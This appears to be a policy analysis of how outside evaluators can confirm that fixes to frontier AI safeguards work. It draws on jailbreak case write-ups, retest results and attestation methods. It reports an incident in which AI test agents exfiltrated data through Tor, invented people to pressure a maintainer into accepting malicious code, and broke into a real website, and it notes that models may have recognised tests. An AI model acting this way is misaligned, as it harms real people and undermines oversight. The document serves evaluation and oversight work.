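Anthropic also says the bypass reached only into a "safety margin". Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to get far past the boundary before the model answers it. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On this view, Amazon's researchers got the model to do routine defensive work that looser settings would have allowed.

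The government evidently took the matter more seriously, since it restricted the model three days after its release. If CNAS is right that the government issued the order because Anthropic didn't act immediately, officials may have been reacting to the company's response as much as to the bypass.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers may have asked only for easy things, and the same wording might also have worked on a task that needs Mythos-level skill. Or harder requests might have triggered the classifiers. Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the easy examples in either case. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require using the technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the only tests it describes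 use the report's own examples.

The severity framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon and other companies has the same gap in view. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses the first criterion but provides little evidence on the other three. A technique that scored low on the first could still be worrying if it worked on many kinds of task.

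Anthropic later let Claude Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much the same kind of work that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That decision fits Anthropic's claim that the risk was low, since the company might not have made it if it had thought the behaviour dangerous in June. It also means that the June fix blocked something Anthropic soon stopped trying to block in newer models.

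### The new classifier and CAISI's test

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

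The 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own replay test. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether it tried reworded versions of the technique. Even at 99%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The fix therefore also relies on Anthropic being right that the remaining answers are useless, or on Anthropic noticing an account that keeps trying.

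CAISI's test should have been the better evidence, because an outside body that attacks the old and new versions with the same methods can show whether a fix made a difference. According to Anthropic, though, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

But the verdict, "extraordinarily strong," is the same for both versions, including the old one that Amazon's researchers got past, so it doesn't show whether the new safeguards are better. Anthropic could have written the same sentence whether CAISI found a large improvement, a small one or none. Anthropic also doesn't say how long CAISI spent, what access it had, whether it replayed Amazon's technique, or whether it looked for new attacks.

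CAISI is the obvious body to supply these details, but it was reportedly told to pause public reports on its model reviews, which would have made that awkward. So the evidence that the government's testers approved of the fix comes from Anthropic's description of their opinion.

The end of the export controls is indirect evidence that the fix worked. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had used the controls to force the model off the market, so it had reason to check the fix before letting the model back. But it was also under pressure to end a costly disruption, and Anthropic doesn't say what result the government required. The lifting of the controls makes it likely that Amazon's technique had mostly stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence about other attacks.

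One of those other attacks was UK AISI's, which had worked on the final launch version. Anthropic had at least three weeks to address it before Fable 5 returned. The post about the return describes a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique but doesn't specify whether it also stops UK AISI's. Much as with GPT-5.5 in April, the public knew that an expert attack had worked but had no outside result for the repaired version.

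Anthropic made later checks by outsiders a little easier. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. After the model's return, Anthropic also published a detailed list of the harms that the classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Outsiders can use the list to tell whether the model gave an answer because a safeguard failed or because Anthropic meant to allow it.

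### GPT-6 Astra: no qualifying jailbreak

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A failure of its safeguards could therefore do more damage than a failure of GPT-5.5's.

Four private firms attacked the safeguards before the release, and OpenAI says they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak first had to get the model to do more of what OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much ability the model retained while jailbroken, using a small part of ExploitBench for screening and the whole benchmark to rate severity.

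This probably reflects some progress since GPT-5.6, when the private firms had findings for OpenAI to mitigate. OpenAI trained Astra harder against jailbreaks, and Astra resisted a set of cyber attack prompts 91.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built those prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison overstates Astra's improvement.

The two private campaigns are also hard to compare. OpenAI first tested whether an attack on GPT-5.6 produced prohibited output on several examples, but for Astra it describes measuring how much an attack gained and how much it reduced the model's ability. Some findings that counted for GPT-5.6 in July might therefore not have qualified for Astra in September. OpenAI does not say how many hours the Astra campaign took. It says the firms used "a testing API", but does not repeat its July statement that the interface mirrored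 the product.

OpenAI's own red-teamers, who had access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and says it is still testing them against new and adapted attacks. It doesn't report that the private firms or anyone else outside the company tested the mitigations. The firms may also have gotten their clean result on a version that predates the mitigations.

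### Outside scores for Astra's safeguards

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, produced the most useful published numbers. It ran a test called BioTIER on the biological safeguards of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra:

| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards let through about half as many harmful requests but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. An outsider can learn far more from figures like these than from a statement that safeguards are strong, because they show both what improved and what got worse.

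The figures still don't confirm a fix. They compare two models with different training, so they can't show which change produced the improvement. OpenAI describes BioTIER as a check on harmful and benign requests, not as a search for jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker may still jailbreak a system that handles plain requests well. OpenAI also writes that SecureBio had "a safeguard configuration" but doesn't say that it was the one used at launch.

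BioTIER's refusal figure includes soft refusals, where the model replies but a panel of other models judges that it hasn't really answered. The remaining 17.1% aren't all equally bad either. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that non-refusals can vary a good deal in risk.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 prompt injections on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from contests held earlier in the year, so the result shows better resistance to a fixed set of known attacks, and an attacker who studied Astra might succeed more often.

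### Where was UK AISI?

UK AISI tested Astra's own conduct in simulations and how well monitors could follow its reasoning, but the model's card reports no UK AISI test of its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's cards from April and July, by contrast, disclosed that UK AISI had broken the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't explain the change. UK AISI may have run short of time. It couldn't complete some of its monitoring tests, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It may also have tested the safeguards without OpenAI reporting it. Or its priorities may have shifted, since it had been investigating an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own tests.

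Lack of time at OpenAI is a less convincing explanation for Astra than for GPT-5.5. Retesting GPT-5.5 in April might have meant postponing its launch. With Astra, OpenAI says it delayed parts of development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. The published record still has no Astra result from the tester that had broken OpenAI's previous two flagship models.

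This makes the private firms' clean result less reassuring. UK AISI has reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so its failure to break Astra would have been significant. OpenAI doesn't name the private firms, so they have no comparable public record.

### OpenAI's replays of old attacks

Before the release, OpenAI tried old jailbreaks on Astra, saying it aimed to make sure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". Two days later, OpenAI said that neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of known attacks had produced any qualifying exploits on ExploitBench.

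If "all" is accurate, the historical jailbreaks should include UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6, and perhaps the one on GPT-5.5 that nobody is known to have retested. Including the GPT-5.5 attack would be the first public sign that OpenAI had replayed it. But the September card refers only to the historical jailbreaks "evaluated" and doesn't list them.

Even a confirmed replay on Astra wouldn't show whether the April fix worked. Astra has different refusal training, and activation classifiers that GPT-5.5 lacked at launch, so the old attack could fail on Astra even if the April fix had done nothing. ExploitBench is also a narrow measure. It counts progress towards working exploits for flaws in one piece of browser software, so an attack could get the model to give plenty of prohibited advice without scoring.

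OpenAI's clearest account of a fix and a retest is for dots, a product built on Astra and launched on 29 September. Dots are always-on agents that handle a user's email, calendar and other work. Internal and external red-teamers tried to trick them into leaking data or exceeding their instructions, and found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

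OpenAI says "we" retested, which leaves open whether the external testers took part. It also launched dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, arguing that the attacks needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. Even so, OpenAI disclosed what kind of weakness the testers found, which layer it changed and how far the retest went, none of which it published about the GPT-5.5 fix.

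### Newer models

OpenAI has kept releasing models and updates, and by late November its *Deployment safety* index listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The outside results from Astra's launch describe a configuration from early September, and each change makes them a poorer guide to what customers use.

FAR.AI's tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 don't rely on the developers' own summaries, but they cover each model at only one point in time. To show whether either company had fixed the weaknesses, FAR.AI would have to attack the updated models again and publish both sets of results.

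## What access would let an evaluator confirm a fix?

To confirm a fix, an evaluator needs the version the public will use, time to attack it, enough information to interpret the result, and permission to publish it. Developers have granted each of these to some tester, but there is no public record of a developer granting all four for the same fix.

### Time on a version that has stopped changing

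To get its last fix tested before a launch, a developer could freeze the exact configuration it intends to launch and reserve a few days for a retest.

Testers rarely get much time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if testing takes 20 days, the developer may change the model so much in that time that the testers' version no longer resembles the released one.

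An evaluator could probably confirm a fix better with a few days on a frozen version than with a month on one that keeps changing. A replay test may take only hours. A fresh search takes longer, but if testers' hours can be added together, three people working eight hours a day for five days could put in the 114 hours that UK AISI would have needed for GPT-5.5.

The testers may break the frozen version too. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so a rule that OpenAI could launch only after a clean retest might have kept the model off the market indefinitely. A more workable rule would let the developer launch anyway if it published the result for the version it launched. Customers would learn more from hearing that experts took 40 hours to break the released safeguards than that they took six hours to break an earlier set.

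Testers also need the old version so they can compare its safeguards with the new ones. Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access to models that updates have replaced, so that other evaluators can repeat a test. CAISI had this kind of access when it tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix. A developer that provides this access has to pay for the extra computing and guard a version with a known weakness.

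### An endpoint that behaves like the product

A freeze helps only if the tester receives the frozen version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its four private red-teaming firms a custom API endpoint "that mirrors product behavior". Such an endpoint is meant to prevent the kind of mismatch that may have spoiled UK AISI's check in April. OpenAI doesn't mention one in its account of UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6, although UK AISI may have had one too.

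The main drawback is the engineering work. Every time the product changes, someone at the developer has to update the endpoint too, or it will stop matching the product. The tester also has to trust the developer's claim that the two match.

Once the product is out, testers can partly check whether its safeguards match the endpoint's by sending the same harmless but borderline prompts to both and comparing what each one blocks. If the product had an extra layer that blocked one in ten of these prompts, a random set of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that exposed the difference. A slightly different threshold would be much harder to spot, so testers need to know the settings to detect it.

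### A list of components, and notice when they change

A configuration manifest would list those settings. A short, invented example shows how a tester might use one:

| Component | Version tested | Version launched |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | C-41 | C-41 |
| Topical classifier | T-7 | T-7 |
| Safety reasoner's policy | P-12 | P-13 |
| Blocking threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Account bans | Off | On |

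The tester can see immediately that the developer rewrote the policy after the test and that the tested accounts were exempt from bans. They could then ask what changed in P-13 and rerun the attacks that the change might affect.

The developer should also tell testers when any safeguard changes during the test. Otherwise, testers may unknowingly combine results from two versions. Some developers adjust their safeguards so often that testers would get too many notices to follow, so the two sides would have to agree on which changes to report.

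Some of these details would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues put filter thresholds and monitor designs in the middle of their three levels of disclosure and warn that leaks could expose the safeguards to attack. Version labels alone reveal very little, so a developer could publish the labels and show the values only to testers.

OpenAI has attested to METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A developer could as easily attest that the tested safeguards were the ones it launched. This would be simpler than a manifest, but it would still be the developer's word unless some technical proof supported it.

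### Seeing inside the safeguards

Outsiders also often can't tell why an attack failed, and grey-box access helps with this. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the private firms and UK AISI the classifier labels and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI says this let the firms probe weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, with grey-box access for a large jump in capability and white-box access for the most consequential releases. They designed this scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't suit safeguard repairs very well. A new classifier may look like a minor update even when experts have just shown that the old one was easy to beat. In that case, testers should get more access than the size of the change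 suggests.

Leaks are the main risk of giving testers access. A tester who knows exactly how a classifier fails has information that criminals would want, and one who works for several developers may accidentally carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything testers open, and document rooms on the developer's premises. Many are standard security practice and shouldn't be hard for a frontier developer to arrange.

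Testers also need to keep some information from developers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that evaluators who use a developer's API hand over their prompts in readable form. These prompts could include attack variants that the testers meant to withhold for a retest. OpenAI offers some testers zero data retention, meaning it doesn't store what they send. A trial on Google's Gemini went further and used secure hardware to hide the prompts from Google.

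### Why one endpoint is not enough

Even a well-built grey-box endpoint differs from the product people use. In 2025, OpenAI found UK AISI's end-to-end testing "especially beneficial" because it exposed gaps in the product's moderation. Those gaps came from how OpenAI had connected the parts, so a tester who sent requests straight to the model and its monitor could have missed them.

Testers who have only the product, by contrast, learn that something blocked them but not what it was, so they search more slowly and may give up on a promising attack. CAISI combined the two approaches when it tested ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version, where it found the flaws that OpenAI fixed within a day.

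A retest could follow the same order, with testers searching for attacks on the grey-box endpoint and then trying the successful ones on the released product. If an attack works on both, the fix has failed. If it works only on the endpoint, the product may have an extra layer of protection, or the two configurations may differ unintentionally, and the manifest should help show which. The most urgent result is an old attack that fails on the endpoint but works on the product, because it means the product the public uses has weaker safeguards than the endpoint.

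### Accounts that survive the test

Exempting testers from bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI in 2025, saves time but removes a layer of defense that real attackers face. The easiest solution is for testers to develop an attack on an exempt account, then repeat it on an ordinary one that OpenAI's staff can't identify as a tester's. Exempt accounts would be valuable to a thief, so they should be few and should expire when the test ends.

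### Testing the product after release

An evaluator who tests through the ordinary product needs no special endpoint and knows that they are testing a version the public uses. FAR.AI tested several developers' models this way.

When testing starts after release, customers are already exposed, and Charnock and colleagues note that caps on the number of requests may keep testers from collecting enough data. Attacking the safeguards may also break the developer's terms of use, so a tester would want a written promise that the developer won't take action. But testing after release doesn't require the developer to find staff, build an endpoint or move a launch date, so it is the natural fallback when a test before release goes wrong.

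### The right to publish, including "could not verify"

Customers benefit from a retest only if they learn the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, and the payment never depends on the results.

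The contracts treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with anything the tester discovers by using them. Non-public models include any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish. This rule makes sense before a launch, but if a tester received the wrong version and OpenAI never releases it, the findings stay confidential after the launch too, unless OpenAI approves their publication or another exception applies. The rule therefore restricts the testers who may most need to warn readers about a mismatch.

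One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on the public version, which is another advantage of testing that version. A separate clause makes the agreement's terms confidential, which could keep a private firm from explaining what access it had.

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and its agreements with government institutes may differ. UK AISI reported a week after GPT-5.5's release that it hadn't verified the final configuration, so it was evidently able to disclose this.

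Giving testers a fairly narrow right to publish without the developer's approval would solve most of this. They could report which configuration they received, how many hours they spent, and whether they confirmed the fix, broke it or couldn't verify it. These facts wouldn't show an attacker how to get past the safeguard. If the fix had failed, the developer might reasonably ask testers to delay publication briefly while it repaired the flaw, as software companies do when a researcher reports one.

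### Proposed standards

Several organisations have proposed rules for outside evaluations, and some of these rules would help with retests. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of these is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A tester checking whether the launch safeguards work probably could not meet this condition without the launch configuration or something very close to it.

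OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published five weeks after GPT-5.5, recommends that evaluators report the safeguards they tested, their methods, their budget and how closely the tested system matches their claim. This would make a mismatch easier to notice, but the playbook doesn't recommend that developers give testers version identifiers, tell them about later changes or reserve time for a retest.

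Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give readers enough information to judge an evaluation's limits. A check that failed because of a configuration issue is one such limit.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about mitigations "in appropriate contexts". A developer that didn't want a retest could probably argue that the context wasn't appropriate.

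### What would have closed the GPT-5.5 gap?

According to OpenAI's playbook, UK AISI's testers attacked GPT-5.5 by using Codex to build a custom harness, a program that runs the model through a task. The harness inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation, kept it there across turns and blocks, and applied it to each of OpenAI's malicious queries. To replay the attack, UK AISI would mostly have had to run the program again. OpenAI describes the attack without mentioning the fix or the failed check.

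The times in this table are rough estimates, since OpenAI hasn't said what the configuration issue was:

| Arrangement | What it would have changed in April | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Might have exposed the fault before the check began | Minutes, if OpenAI already kept one |
| Parity endpoint | Would probably have prevented the fault | None in April, but OpenAI would have had to build it earlier |
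| Reserved retest period | Would have left time to correct the version and test again | About a day for a replay, or a week for a fresh search |
| Grey-box access | Would have shown which layer now stopped the attack | Little or none beyond the retest |
| Exempt account | Would have kept earlier flags from affecting the result | Little or none beyond the retest |
| Ordinary product | Would have shown whether the attack worked on what customers had | About a day after the release |
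| Right to publish | Little, because UK AISI did report that it couldn't verify the fix | None |

One attack had worked on every query. The quickest way to check fully whether it still worked would have been to give UK AISI a corrected version and one more day. If OpenAI couldn't spare the day, UK AISI could have run its harness on the public product on 24 April and published a one-line result. Either way, customers could have had the answer by the end of April. Neither check would have shown that new attacks were much harder to find, which would have taken about another week.

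### Launch delays, leaks and staff time

A developer that waits a week for a retest loses sales and may lose ground to a rival that doesn't wait. But a replay takes about a day, and OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. A developer can also release most of a model on time and limit the riskiest cyber help to approved users until the retest is over.

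Staff time is a stronger objection to deep access than to basic checks. UK AISI's 2025 campaign required bespoke work from OpenAI, including custom configurations and regular meetings. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. Much of the work on a manifest or a parity endpoint can also be reused, and it would help the developer's own testers.

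The risk of leaks depends on what the testers receive. Replaying an attack that UK AISI invented reveals almost nothing new, but a search for new attacks with live classifier labels produces a record of where the safeguards are weak. A developer worried about leaks can restrict new searches and still allow replays.

### When tests reached real people

In August 2026, UK AISI and OpenAI disclosed incidents that gave developers a more serious reason for caution. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

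On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no real-world harm.

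AISI reviewed 122 runs on seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), one of Sol's two actions was to reuse an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

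Evaluators, like developers, sometimes run a different test from the one they intended. OpenAI also reported an incident at Irregular, which had told the models that they had no internet access when a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. AISI made a configuration mistake too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, although AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour.

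AISI has since tightened control of internet access, started adding live monitoring, and planned an outside review by METR. OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for lowered safeguards. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

These incidents are a good reason for stricter containment when testers remove safeguards, but a much weaker reason to prevent them from retesting a fix. A retest needs the safeguards switched on, and a replay usually doesn't need the open internet. Testers who want to switch off one layer to study another can do so on an isolated network. A pause on all outside cyber testing would also stop retests, even though only testing with safeguards removed caused the incidents.

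Ticong reports that severely harmful actions occurred in about 30% of Anthropic's simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from about 80% with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were in a test. If they recognised the test, even perfect access to the right version wouldn't be enough to confirm the improvement.

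### Mythos 5.1 and national security

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI beforehand. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. The *Financial Times* first reported this, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report that similar American organisations did get access.

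Anthropic had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the British Cabinet Office's reply that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither statement explains why Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI. Ticong points out that AISI could test Mythos 5 even though it was also limited to selected US organisations. The July incident may have made Anthropic or the US government more cautious, but neither has said so publicly.

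For confirming safeguard fixes, Claude Fable 5.1 is a more important model to test than Mythos 5.1, because it has the safeguards that the public encounters. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model with relaxed safeguards. Studying it is still useful, because a tester can learn which dangerous abilities Fable 5.1's safeguards have to contain and choose harder tasks for a retest.

Governments have some good reasons to limit who sees a model before release. Early access could reveal unpatched flaws in widely used software, and each additional laboratory with access gives spies another target. These reasons apply more strongly to a model without safeguards than to a product that will go on sale worldwide within days. According to press reports, the White House's September request to keep new models from UK AISI did not distinguish between the two.

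The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the *Telegraph* on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported an assurance from Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that UK AISI would keep its early access. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still can't compel a company to share a model. Over six weeks, it had lost access to one model and nearly lost access to others.

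## Can a developer prove which configuration was tested?

A developer can prove quite a lot about the model and code it is running, but no public record shows that anyone has done so for a frontier model's full safeguard stack. The simplest method, signing a list of file fingerprints, takes almost no computation. The strongest is a mathematical proof of the model's computation, which can take dozens of times as long as running the model.

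### A signed list of fingerprints

A configuration manifest that lists version labels can be wrong, since someone can change a file and forget to change its label. A developer can avoid this by listing each file's hash, a short string that a standard program computes from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

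In this invented example, with shortened hashes, the developer raised a blocking threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 after the test:

| Component | Hash when tested | Hash at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Topical classifier | 27d0 | 27d0 |
| Activation classifier | e51b | e51b |
| Blocking threshold | c86e | 4b72 |
| Policy file | 0ad9 | 0ad9 |
| The whole list | 71fc | d305 |

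The evaluator can tell that the threshold moved without seeing the model's weights or the threshold itself. If the developer had shared only the last row, the evaluator would know that something had changed but not what.

A threshold is easy to recover from its hash because there are so few plausible values. An attacker could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can append a long secret number to the threshold before hashing it. The developer has to use the same secret number both times, or the hash will change even when the threshold hasn't.

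The developer then signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the list since, so the developer can't later give a different account of what it supplied. In a dispute, an auditor with access to the files can recompute the hashes.

However, a signed manifest doesn't prove that the system the tester used was running the listed files. A developer could sign an accurate list of the launch configuration and then connect the tester to a different one by mistake. If UK AISI's version of GPT-5.5 was missing a component, a manifest that the running system generated automatically would probably have revealed it, but one that an employee copied from the launch plan would not have.

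### Letting the hardware sign

Hardware attestation reduces this problem because a chip, not an employee, reports what is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator can check one:

1. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads.
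2. The chip signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The signed report includes a fresh random number from the evaluator, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The evaluator compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends data only if they match.

To know which hashes to expect, the evaluator or someone they trust has to rebuild the software from its source code and get an identical copy. Otherwise, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not what that software does.

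Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to check that a released model is the one that was tested. An enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the loaded model's hash matches, and stops if it doesn't. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would catch a developer who deployed the wrong version by accident.

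The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in a type of enclave that couldn't use a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The enclave accounted for only part of the extra cost, since running the same model on the same kind of processor without an enclave still cost $2.61.

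Newer graphics chips support enclaves directly, and the overhead is now small. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured a throughput loss of less than 3% on an Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a test by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The overhead was 6.7% in normal use and 33.4% with tools that recorded the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which provides enclaves, but Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also found a low single-digit percentage loss of throughput on Nvidia's newer B200 chip. Overhead is therefore a weak reason not to attest a large model.

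Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's own H100 documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the enclave's protections. This gap probably matters little when the aim is to catch honest mistakes, but more if the evaluator suspects the developer of cheating.

### The Gemini trial

The most advanced public trial of an enclave for outside testing used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested the model with prompts about harmful content. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the testers couldn't see the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) called it the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

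The double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model was a large step beyond a 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial used only public material, including GPT-2, a 2019 model. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for both.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. They also couldn't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the testers partly depended on the company whose model they were testing.

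The trial's main purpose was to keep the test questions secret, and it did so under these conditions. Confirming a safeguard fix would also require a way to link the model in the enclave to the one customers use, such as the check Schnabl and colleagues designed. Trask and colleagues don't describe one.

### Attesting a safeguard

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied attestation to a safeguard in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an AI agent and an open-source guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs, inside an enclave. Users could ask for signed proof that the guardrail had run before they received a response. When they changed one line of the guardrail's code, the hash stopped matching in all ten trials. Running inside the enclave made responses and checks take 25% to 38% longer, and each proof added about a tenth of a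 second.

However, the agent got its answers from GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the content guardrail also used an outside service to run Llama Guard 3. The attestation covered the code that contacted these services, but not the models they ran. If a service had switched models, the hash in the enclave would have stayed the same.

A frontier developer's stack has many more such connections, since its router, models and classifiers may run on different machines. Each machine would need its own attestation, and the evaluator would need proof that the request had passed through all of them. The enclave also needs to measure thresholds and policy files, because a program that fetches its settings after starting can behave differently without its hash changing.

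Google's Private AI Compute, which handles users' private AI requests, is an attested system made up of several connected services. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed it with ten consultants and 100 person-days of work. The review covered several parts, including the relay that hides users' network addresses, the front-end server and the encryption between services. Attesting such a system is therefore feasible, but a proper outside check takes much longer than a typical pre-launch retest.

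Account history is harder to cover with attestation, because attesting the enforcement code won't reveal that one user gets stricter treatment than another based on their history. The developer could include the test account's access level and risk status in the signed report, so the evaluator at least knows which treatment the account received.

Even a complete attestation wouldn't show that the safeguards are effective. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a user could have received valid proof that the guardrail had run on a response it should have blocked. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. In a retest, proof that the tested configuration matches the product's shows only that the tester's result applies to the product, even if the tester broke the safeguards.

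### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that works much like a hash. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined such proofs over a whole dataset to show that a model with private weights reached a stated score.

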